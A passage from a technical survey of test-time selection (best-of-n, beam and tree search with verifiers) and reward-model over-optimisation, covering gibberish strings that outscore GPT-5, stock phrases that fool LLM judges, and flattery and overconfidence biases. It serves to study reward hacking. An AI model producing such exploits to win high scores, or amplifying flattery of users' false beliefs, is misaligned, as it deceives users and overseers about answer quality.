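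Rerunning a check helps if its errors are random. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Repeated runs would expose many of these cases, but they would not help with the missing decimals in the HumanEval example, because that program passes the standard tests every time.

Language models that judge answers sometimes reject correct ones and accept wrong ones. Iyengar tested eight of them on MATH-500 and found that at least six accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change made wrong answers less likely to pass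 and, with 64 candidates per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that extra checking made a model's rankings of its own solutions steadier, but that wrong solutions still ranked above correct ones. It estimates that consistent bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the amount of checking grows.

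### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof, so f is zero. In the two-group example, unlimited attempts would solve all the solvable problems and return nothing for the others. The only downside of extra attempts is the computing time they use, and a rise in the share of problems solved at least once is a real improvement.

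The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express the intended problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that ignores this can mean something different from the original. If a translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that is worthless to the user.

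If the formal statement is fixed in advance, an expert can check it once per problem, however many proofs the system tries. Brown and colleagues suggest having a system translate informal problems into Lean so that it can use the proof checker on them. But if the system makes a new translation for each attempt, some attempts will prove the wrong statement and pass. The procedure then has an f above zero as a check on the original problem, and repeated attempts carry the same risk as they do with weak software tests.

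## Search that consults the verifier at every step

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so it uses as much computation on a solution that went wrong in its second line as on a correct one. Step-level beam search scores solutions while the model is still writing them. For a mathematics problem, for example, the model first writes K versions of the solution's opening step. A verifier scores them, and the system keeps the b with the highest scores. The model then continues each of these in K/b ways, which makes K partial solutions again, and the cycle repeats until b solutions are complete. With K = 64 and b = 8, the system discards 56 partial solutions at every step. At the end, the system picks one answer from the eight remaining solutions by a vote or a final score.

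A step verifier's score can mean one of two things. An outcome-supervised value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right final answer. A process reward model, in the strict sense, estimates whether each step is correct. A step that correctly expands a bracket but is unlikely to lead to the right answer should get a high score from the process reward model and a low one from the value model. Researchers often call both kinds of verifier process reward models.

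Unlike beam search, tree search can return to a partial solution it has abandoned. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes the best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows the tree of partial solutions down to an unexplored point, favouring branches that have scored well but sometimes trying others. It adds possible next steps there, has the model continue one of them to a full solution, and scores the result. That score updates the average for every step along the path, so a branch that scored badly early on can recover.

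### How selection compounds

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the system keeps the best of 8 continuations at each one. It generates 80 steps, as much text as 8 complete solutions. But each round can multiply a continuation's probability by up to 8, and these factors multiply across rounds. The probability of a complete solution can therefore increase by a factor of up to 8^10, about a billion, compared with 8 for best-of-8. Each round also adds up to 1.2 nats of KL divergence, so ten rounds can reach 12 nats. Best-of-n would need about 460,000 complete solutions to reach the same divergence.

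Step-level search can be much more efficient than best-of-n. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each sampled step has a 50% chance of being right, and the verifier is perfect. A search that samples eight candidates per step gets all ten steps right 96% of the time. Best-of-8 does so 0.8% of the time, because each complete attempt has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

Step-level search helps exploits just as much. Suppose one continuation in five contains a phrase that makes the verifier score it above any without it. A solution with this phrase in every step appears about once in 10 million samples. Best-of-8 returns such a solution in fewer than one in a million attempts, while step-level search returns one in 16% of attempts.

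Beirami and colleagues extended their KL bound to this kind of blockwise selection. The extended bound is the one-round formula multiplied by the number of rounds, and *CoDe* (2025) gives the same bound for image generators that work in steps. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper bounds for selecting among K continuations of every 16-token block of an answer. They rise from 2.9 nats at K = 2 to 27.7 nats at K = 16. Best-of-n would need about 3 trillion samples to match the higher figure.

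Keeping more partial solutions does not by itself strengthen the selection. If the system keeps b out of K, the cap for a randomly chosen survivor is K/b per step, which increases if only K is raised but stays the same if K and b both double.

### Errors over many steps

If a search discards every partial solution that could still succeed, it can recover only by backtracking. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show how this risk accumulates. If a search that keeps one partial solution has a 3% chance of making a fatal choice at each step, it has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 steps without one. Generating more candidates per step makes it more likely that at least one can still succeed, but it also makes it more likely that a candidate that can't succeed gets a very high score by chance.

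A wider beam helps because the search drops every viable partial solution only if b doomed ones outscore them all. This protection is strongest when the verifier's errors are independent, as this part of Joo and Klabjan's theory assumes. If the verifier overrates a family of similar partial solutions, they can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty when the selected partial solutions resemble one another.

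*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) also considers a verifier whose scores are correct but arrive one step late. All continuations of the same partial solution then get the same score, so a method that only moves forward along one path can't use the score to choose between them. The paper's algorithm sometimes erases the latest step, so it can undo a bad choice after the late score arrives. The paper proves that this prevents errors from growing with output length for a broad class of verifier errors.

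### Yu, Li and Wang's comparison with plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling solutions independently in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. In two further tests, they left one difficulty level of MATH out of the training data and tested on it. They trained value models on the solutions these two models generated, labelled by whether the final answer was right, and process reward models on a public set of step labels.

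In one series of experiments, they raised b, the number of finished solutions, and kept K/b at 8. In the other, they kept b at 8 and raised K. They compared methods at equal numbers of finished solutions. This favours beam search, which generates about eight times as much text per finished solution when K/b = 8.

The table shows beam search's advantage over plain sampling for DeepSeekMath when each method finished 1 or 32 solutions. The advantage is the difference, in percentage points, in the share of problems solved at least once.

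| MATH problems | Value model, 1 | Value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
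| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In most of these results, beam search solved more problems as b grew but lost its advantage because plain sampling improved faster. The solved-at-least-once rate also rewards variety, and 32 independent solutions can try many approaches, while 32 survivors of a beam search may share most of their early steps. This rate is the right measure if a proof checker will examine every finished solution. If a learned scorer has to pick one, plain sampling would probably lose part of its lead because the scorer would miss some correct solutions.

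In the second series, where selection at each step gets stronger, raising K brought no improvement and in some settings lowered the solved-at-least-once rate in absolute terms.

To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang had the model complete each partial solution several times, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. With the value model, K = 64 and b = 8, between 77% and 89% of failed searches had discarded every valid partial solution at some step. In the rest, the model had failed to produce a valid one at some step. The labels are imperfect, since a few completions can miss a difficult route or reach the right answer by luck, but the difference between the two groups is large. Searches were most likely to discard every valid candidate when few were valid.

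Replacing strict selection with a random draw that favoured high scores kept a valid partial solution more often, by up to 11.8 percentage points. On MATH, the draw that came closest to ignoring the scores did best. A random set of eight is more varied than the top eight, and only one member needs to be valid, so the scores could still have been informative. Yu, Li and Wang measured this gain at single selection steps, not over whole searches.

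They did not test larger verifiers or more training data, either of which might reduce these failures. Their process reward models may have been especially weak because the public step labels were noisy and incomplete.

### Problem difficulty and stronger verifiers

In an earlier and influential experiment, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of the final answer. Their paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets but was often less accurate at large ones.

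Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. They suggest that on easy problems the verifier is mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems, the model seldom finds a correct solution without guidance.

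Some of the solutions that search found clearly exploited the verifier, either by ending in repetitive steps with little content or by consisting of only one or two steps. A variant that looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each candidate should have made the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of compute.

Yu, Li and Wang found the largest losses on hard problems, which seems to contradict this. But Snell and colleagues scored one chosen answer per problem, and for that, finding a few correct solutions is more useful than producing a varied set. When Yu, Li and Wang compared single solutions, the gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, much as in the 2024 experiment.

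PaLM 2 is an old model, and newer tests use verifiers trained on more and better data. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of mathematical problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found this verifier to be better than other step verifiers of its size.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
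| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.8% to 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Keeping the best of 20 continuations at each step | 71.2% |
| At least one of 8 samples correct | 79.8% |

None of the searches beat best-of-8, although they generated considerably more text. Among those in the table, only the strictest, which kept a single continuation, was significantly less accurate. Another search, which always extended the highest-scoring unexplored partial solution, reached only 46.0% accuracy. The verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Unlike best-of-n, beam search depends on these less reliable early scores.

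Joo and Klabjan obtained a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier. Across 16 combinations of generator, benchmark and budget, beam search was more accurate than best-of-n in five, less accurate in nine and equal in two. Beam search's accuracy still rose for all eight pairs of generator and benchmark when the budget increased from 16 to 64. Their penalty for similarity raised accuracy in most settings, for example from 66.4% to 70.2% on MATH-500 with the Phi-3.5-mini model.

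Other tests favour step-level search. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), Monte Carlo tree search performed best as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search and then best-of-n. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy in 14 languages rose steadily with the budget. A 72-billion-parameter verifier did better than a 7-billion-parameter one at similar total compute, even though the smaller one left more compute for search.

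*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers for beam search while keeping the rest of the method the same. The searches covered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, keeping between one and four partial solutions and generating the same number of continuations from each. With a trained step verifier, going from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, depending on the model. When each model scored its own text by how predictable it was, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen and fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. Llama's fall was only about one and a half times its standard error, so the evidence that accuracy didn't improve is stronger than the evidence that it fell.

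In their theory, the largest useful number of candidates is 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)), where Δ is how much higher correct candidates score on average and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The theory assumes that exactly one of the n candidates is correct, however large n is, so a random pick is right 1/n of the time. Beyond the threshold, the best wrong candidate usually outscores the correct one, but picking the highest-scoring candidate is still better than picking at random, as it is at every n. Any real decline must come from something the theory leaves out, such as errors that favour bad steps.

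Larger and newer generators do not remove the problem. According to *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam size exceeded 2, and wider beams did not help GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B.

### Repeated selection by a robot

The robot in Khattar and colleagues' experiments also selects from candidates at every step, but it carries out each choice before making the next. With 75 candidates per choice and up to 40 choices per attempt, the total KL divergence can reach about 133 nats. Safe completion over all tasks still rose slightly, as described earlier, so even a very large KL divergence does not necessarily make results worse.

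The researchers tested 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75 candidates. Besides the random shifts in object positions, they tested two errors that made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. In the tasks with simulated human hands, safe completion had fallen from 82% to 70% with 10 attempts per task. When they raised the number of attempts to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% at 30 candidates to 64% at 75.

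Some unsafe actions were chosen because their progress towards the goal outweighed a predicted safety violation, and others because the simulator wrongly predicted that they were safe. To isolate the second kind, Khattar and colleagues reconsidered recorded decisions using a rule that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe. With random position errors, the rule chose an unsafe action 95 times from 5 candidates and 161 times from 75. The simulator had predicted that these actions were safe, so no filter based on the same predictions could have caught them.

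They tried two remedies with 75 candidates. The first picked a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores. At the best setting for each error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they compared the settings on the same tasks.

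The second remedy kept the random draw but changed the relative weights of safety and progress. With an over-responsive arm, this raised safe completion in the human-hands group to 86%. Over the 57 tasks not used to fit the weights, however, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and with an under-responsive arm it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%.

### Exact search in machine translation

Translation systems used beam search long before anyone applied it to reasoning steps. They search word by word and usually score a whole sentence by the probability the translation model itself gives it. There are normally too many possible sentences to find the highest-scoring one, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding a word can never raise a sentence's probability, so their algorithm can drop any partial translation that already scores below the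 best complete one found so far.

Ordinary beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. Finding that translation often made the output worse, because it was frequently the empty sentence.

If the model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. An empty translation scores higher if the probability of stopping before the first word is 0.001. Other good translations share the remaining probability, and all of them can score lower than the empty one too.

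The decline begins well before the search is exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes an English–German test in which translation quality peaked at a beam size of 10, and larger beams produced translations that were too short. In the example above, the empty sentence can be the most probable output, but ordinary sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

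## What is excluded by choosing only among a model's own samples

Exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty sentence, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. An unrestricted search for the highest reward can stray even further from normal language. Reward models are trained on comparisons between readable answers, which does little to determine how they score gibberish, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. Among so many strings, some may score extremely high by accident, and a search over all of them can find one.

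Best-of-n can return only a sample the model has just written. If all 16 drafts about the wine stain are readable, the winner is readable too, even if the reward model would score some piece of gibberish higher.

### How improbable an optimised string can be

Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly, without requiring them to look like language. The highest-scoring string they found had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. It would take roughly 10^582 samples from that model to produce the string once.

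Any particular long text is improbable, however, even a sensible one. If a model gives each token of a good 133-token answer a probability of one half, that exact answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^40. This does not matter for best-of-n, because a vast number of other answers are just as good. Likewise, the chance that sampling finds an exploit depends on the total probability of all the outputs that contain it.

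The optimised string is instead improbable because its tokens are hardly more predictable to the language model than random ones. Averaging its log-probability over its 133 tokens gives a probability of about 1 in 24,000 per token, compared with 1 in 32,000 for tokens picked uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary. A chat model seldom generates even a few tokens this improbable in a row.

The string's reward was modest, at 2.24 compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own text. Kwa and colleagues considered a system that returns this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally. Its KL divergence from the original model is 13.35 nats, but its average reward is only about 0.02 points higher. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at about 1.7 million samples, where it would raise the average reward by about five standard deviations if scores were normally distributed.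 The experiment shows how far direct optimisation can move from anything a model would write, but it did not find a large exploit. A better search might have found one, since Kwa and colleagues could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

### Scores among ordinary samples

Restricting the choice to ordinary text would not help much if the reward model sometimes made enormous errors in scoring it. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with artificial scores for n up to 65,536. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, true quality began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000, although the errors varied only half as much as quality did. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising.

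They then checked whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with Starling and with a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had written, each starting from five random tokens. The scores looked approximately normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

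The result for Llama's text is the most relevant to best-of-n, and it is somewhat reassuring. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, because large errors could in principle cancel large differences in quality. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little information about rarer outputs. It has an 85% chance of missing an exploit that appears once in 100,000 texts.

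### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A stronger search did find large exploits. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text with high scores. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They tested two versions of the search (A and B in the table), each on 100 prompts with eight outputs per prompt, and repeated the experiment on a related reward model based on Qwen. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

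| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from search A | +33.6 | +16.9 |
| Gibberish from search B | +43.8 | +14.8 |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 outputs of search B outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, as did 97.6% of the outputs of search A. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a string of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. By the usual formula for converting score differences into preferences, search B's average lead of 26 points implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that people would choose the gibberish.

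The random tokens serve as a control, showing that strangeness alone does not earn a high reward. They were just as meaningless as the strings found by search, but none outscored GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model. Eight random strings for the same prompt typically scored between −4.2 and −2.3, so drawing more would raise the best score very slowly. Search B also started badly, averaging −18.15 before training. It took thousands of rounds of feedback from the reward model to find strings that earn a high reward.

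This protects best-of-n in two ways. A chat model rarely breaks down into gibberish, and when it does, the reward model will usually give it a low score. The length of the exploits adds further protection. When Zhang and colleagues cut the outputs of search A to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the Llama-based model scored them below GPT-5's average. The score jumped from about +7 to above +30 only when the last 256 tokens were included. A model sampling normally would have to keep producing the right kind of nonsense for about 2,000 tokens, although a different search might find shorter exploits.

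The reward model's high rank on RewardBench 2 is compatible with these failures, because the benchmark tests choices among readable answers, which are the kind best-of-n makes. A reward model can be good at choosing among samples even if the string it scores highest overall is worthless.

### Support and practical support

The support of a base distribution is the set of outputs with non-zero probability. Language models calculate token probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each token's raw score and divides by the total. Since e to any power is positive, every token has non-zero probability at every step, and the support includes every string up to the length limit. Strictly speaking, then, best-of-n excludes none of these strings, and with unlimited samples it would eventually find the same gibberish as an argmax of the reward over all of them.

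The practical support contains only the outputs likely enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. It has no sharp boundary, and it grows with the number of requests as well as with n. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day with best-of-100, and one draft in 10 million contains an exploit that outscores everything else. About ten users a day will receive the exploit, compared with about one every ten days without selection.

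Short exploits are much easier to reach than long ones, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a particular odd token has a 1 in 24,000 chance of appearing in a given position, best-of-60,000 has a 92% chance of drawing it there at least once. Two such tokens in a row appear about once in 580 million samples.

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give every other token a probability of exactly zero, so a text that needs an excluded token at any step can never be sampled. With k = 50, at most 10^340 of the roughly 10^940 possible 200-token texts remain. The excluded texts can include good answers that need a rare word.

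Truncation makes the remaining texts more likely. With p = 0.9, it can raise each remaining token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.9, which compounds to about 1.4 billion over 200 tokens. Best-of-n can then raise a text's probability further, up to its amplification cap, which is relative to the truncated distribution.

The outputs a model is likely to sample also depend on the request. If a user asks it to repeat a strange passage word for word, it may well produce text that it would almost never write otherwise.

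### Readable exploits

Readable but bad answers can also score highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Each of the three leading reward models they tested had a different weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long texts with nonsense in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation.

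Bukharin and colleagues paired these answers with ordinary ones and asked people to compare them. In 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model, people preferred the answer with the lower score. When they instead trained a model to maximise the score, well past the point of best performance, the figure was only 18% to 24%. In a related test with a gold reward model, such training often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Deliberately searching for failures therefore makes reward models look much less reliable than ordinary optimisation does. Neither method shows how often an untrained model would produce these failures by chance, which is the rate that matters for best-of-n.

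Flattery, vague claims and unnecessary jargon are more of a concern, because language models often write them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one such feature at a time, then compared which versions models and people chose. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Trained reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

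The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. A reward model can learn this preference as a general rule and apply it where such structure does not help.

### When selection increases flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when best-of-n makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Best-of-n favours the highest-scoring drafts, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing drafts are over-represented among them.

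Suppose 30% of drafts agree with the false belief, but 60% of the top-scoring tenth do. Best-of-16 then returns an agreeing answer 54% of the time, and best-of-100 60% of the time. If instead only 10% of the top tenth agree, best-of-16 lowers the rate to 14%. Best-of-n can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on the reward model.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that when Starling's reward model selected among OpenChat-3.5's answers, flattering feedback became clearly less common as n grew. One explanation it suggests is that the reward model learned from comparisons made by a language model, and so was not directly exposed to people's preference for answers that agree with them.

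### Confidence and length

A bias toward overconfidence is more consistent across reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the Llama-based one that Zhang and colleagues attacked. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Best-of-n with these reward models would therefore tend to pick confident-sounding drafts, whether or not they are right.

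Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long-winded correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they more often gave a concise wrong answer the higher score. The developers of the newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards others, and lists overconfidence, flattery and invented supporting details among those still present in leading reward models.

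### Exploits that work on model judges

Some systems select answers with a model judge, a general-purpose language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges marked responses as correct when they contained only a stock opening phrase and no solution, even when the judge could see the reference answer. Some judges accepted well over half of these empty responses on certain question sets, while GPT-o1 and Claude 4 accepted far fewer. After the researchers retrained judges on similar examples, those judges accepted almost none. Because these responses are short and use common words, a model is much more likely to sample them than a long string of gibberish.

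Newer judges have lost some of the older biases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict, at most about 0.01. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that, when one answer had added padding, three judges favoured the longer version, Claude favoured the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Both results can be true because a correlation pooled over many prompts can be close to zero even if length affects the verdict on particular prompts. Best-of-n always compares answers to the same prompt.

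In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed details that should not affect a verdict. They counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they only repeated the question. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges from 2024. All five newer judges penalised padding. Emotional language and invented citations still affected their verdicts, and a citation on the better answer could count against it. Some of these effects may reflect sound judgment, since some citations were implausible and the emotional rewrites may also have been less clear.

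Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return only a probability for each option. The decisions that irrelevant details changed were mostly close ones. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when that probability was above 0.9.

In best-of-n sampling, the gap in quality between the best draft and the second best tends to shrink as n grows. If quality is normally distributed, the better of two drafts leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best of 100 leads the second best by only 0.36. A reward model's small bonus for a confident tone will seldom change the choice between two random drafts, but it can easily decide the choice among several excellent ones.

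## When selected outputs change the sampler

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so an exploit that appears in one draft in a million stays that rare for the next request. This protection weakens when the selected outputs influence what the model produces next. A developer can train the model on them, a search program can put them in the next prompt, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring outputs after every batch. All three change the base distribution, and outputs that were too rare to find by sampling can become common.

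Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to each prompt, trains the model until it exactly reproduces the distribution of the highest-scoring answers, and repeats the process. After one round, an answer scores below the original model's t quantile with probability t^16. After two rounds, the probability is (t^16)^16 = t^256, the same as for best-of-256 with the original model. The table shows how common an exploit becomes if it outscores every other answer and starts at one answer in a million.

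| Rounds of training | Equivalent n for the original model | Share of answers with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

Five rounds use 80 samples per prompt instead of a million, but real training only approximates this process. In the first round, the developer would need about 62,500 prompts to expect one winner with the exploit, so a small training set would probably miss it. Training can also make a habit much more common than it was among the winners.

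### Reinforcement learning against the same reward models

Gao and colleagues also optimised their proxy reward models with reinforcement learning, using PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the model in many small steps. The gold score again rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted it:

R = d(α − β log d)

As before, R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times as large, or at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. With best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

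The same value of α fitted the reinforcement-learning results for every size of reward model, so only β changed. The KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest reduction in β increases it substantially. If β falls enough to raise α/β from 2 to 3, the KL divergence at the peak becomes 7.4 times as large.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. Best-of-n always selects from the original model's outputs, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model from the previous step, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

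The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score then reached a higher peak.

Penalizing KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

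They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh human comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up to d, splitting the training into k equal stages raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the predicted gain grows without limit.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

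KL divergence counts every change in the output probabilities, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose half the carpet answers begin with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes them all begin with "Sure". The divergence is 0.69 nats, slightly more than for best-of-4, even though the advice is the same. If training instead raises the share of answers recommending bleach from 1% to 10% and leaves the rest in proportion, the divergence is only 0.14 nats, less than for best-of-2.

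Within a single method, KL divergence still gives smooth curves and consistent peaks. But a limit of 10 nats that is safe for reinforcement learning may be far past the peak for best-of-n, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. Proxy score is a better common scale, although it does not make the two curves identical.

### Whether training breaks correlations that filtering preserves

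Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) started a long online discussion about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more dangerous than filtering. A commenter writing as davidad argued that it is. People tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, including made-up ones. In ordinary text, writing that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other information, and a language model learns this correlation. Filtering selects among outputs that still have the correlation, while RLHF can train the model to produce answers that look well reasoned but lack that coherence and consistency.

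Erik Jenner gave a simple mathematical version in the discussion of Buck's post. X is the proxy and Y is the quality. They are normally distributed and positively correlated, and only X is visible. If the correlation is 0.5, the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 has, on average, an X 3.24 standard deviations above its mean and a Y 1.62 above its own. Training could instead raise the average of X by 3.24 standard deviations without changing Y.

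Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described how training might do this. Their imaginary model mixes three components, with weights that add up to 1. A makes answers both true and persuasive, B makes them only true, and C makes them only persuasive. The trainer can measure only persuasiveness. If C is slightly more persuasive than A, training moves all the weight to C, and truthfulness falls to zero.

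For example, suppose the three weights start equal, A and B average 1.0, C averages 1.1, and each varies with a standard deviation of 1. Before selection, truthfulness averages 0.67. Training raises persuasiveness from 0.70 to 1.10 and lowers truthfulness to 0. Best-of-3 reaches the same persuasiveness but raises truthfulness to 0.87. If C were much more persuasive than A, though, best-of-n would need an enormous number of samples to match the persuasiveness that training reaches.

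Buck replied that training with a KL penalty should behave much like filtering. At its optimum, this training multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/w), where w is the penalty weight, so it too favours outputs the original model could already produce. In Jenner's example, this would raise Y by 1.62 along with X, with a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the original model. Shifting X alone would give a divergence of 7.0 nats, so the penalty is smaller for the change that improves both.

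This reply depends on training getting close to the optimum. Marks's imaginary model can't get close, because training can only change the weights of its three components. Paul Christiano agreed that with a KL penalty, such limits are the only source of the mismatch. Without a penalty, he expected the outcome to depend on the details of training, but the two methods seemed quite similar to him in practice.

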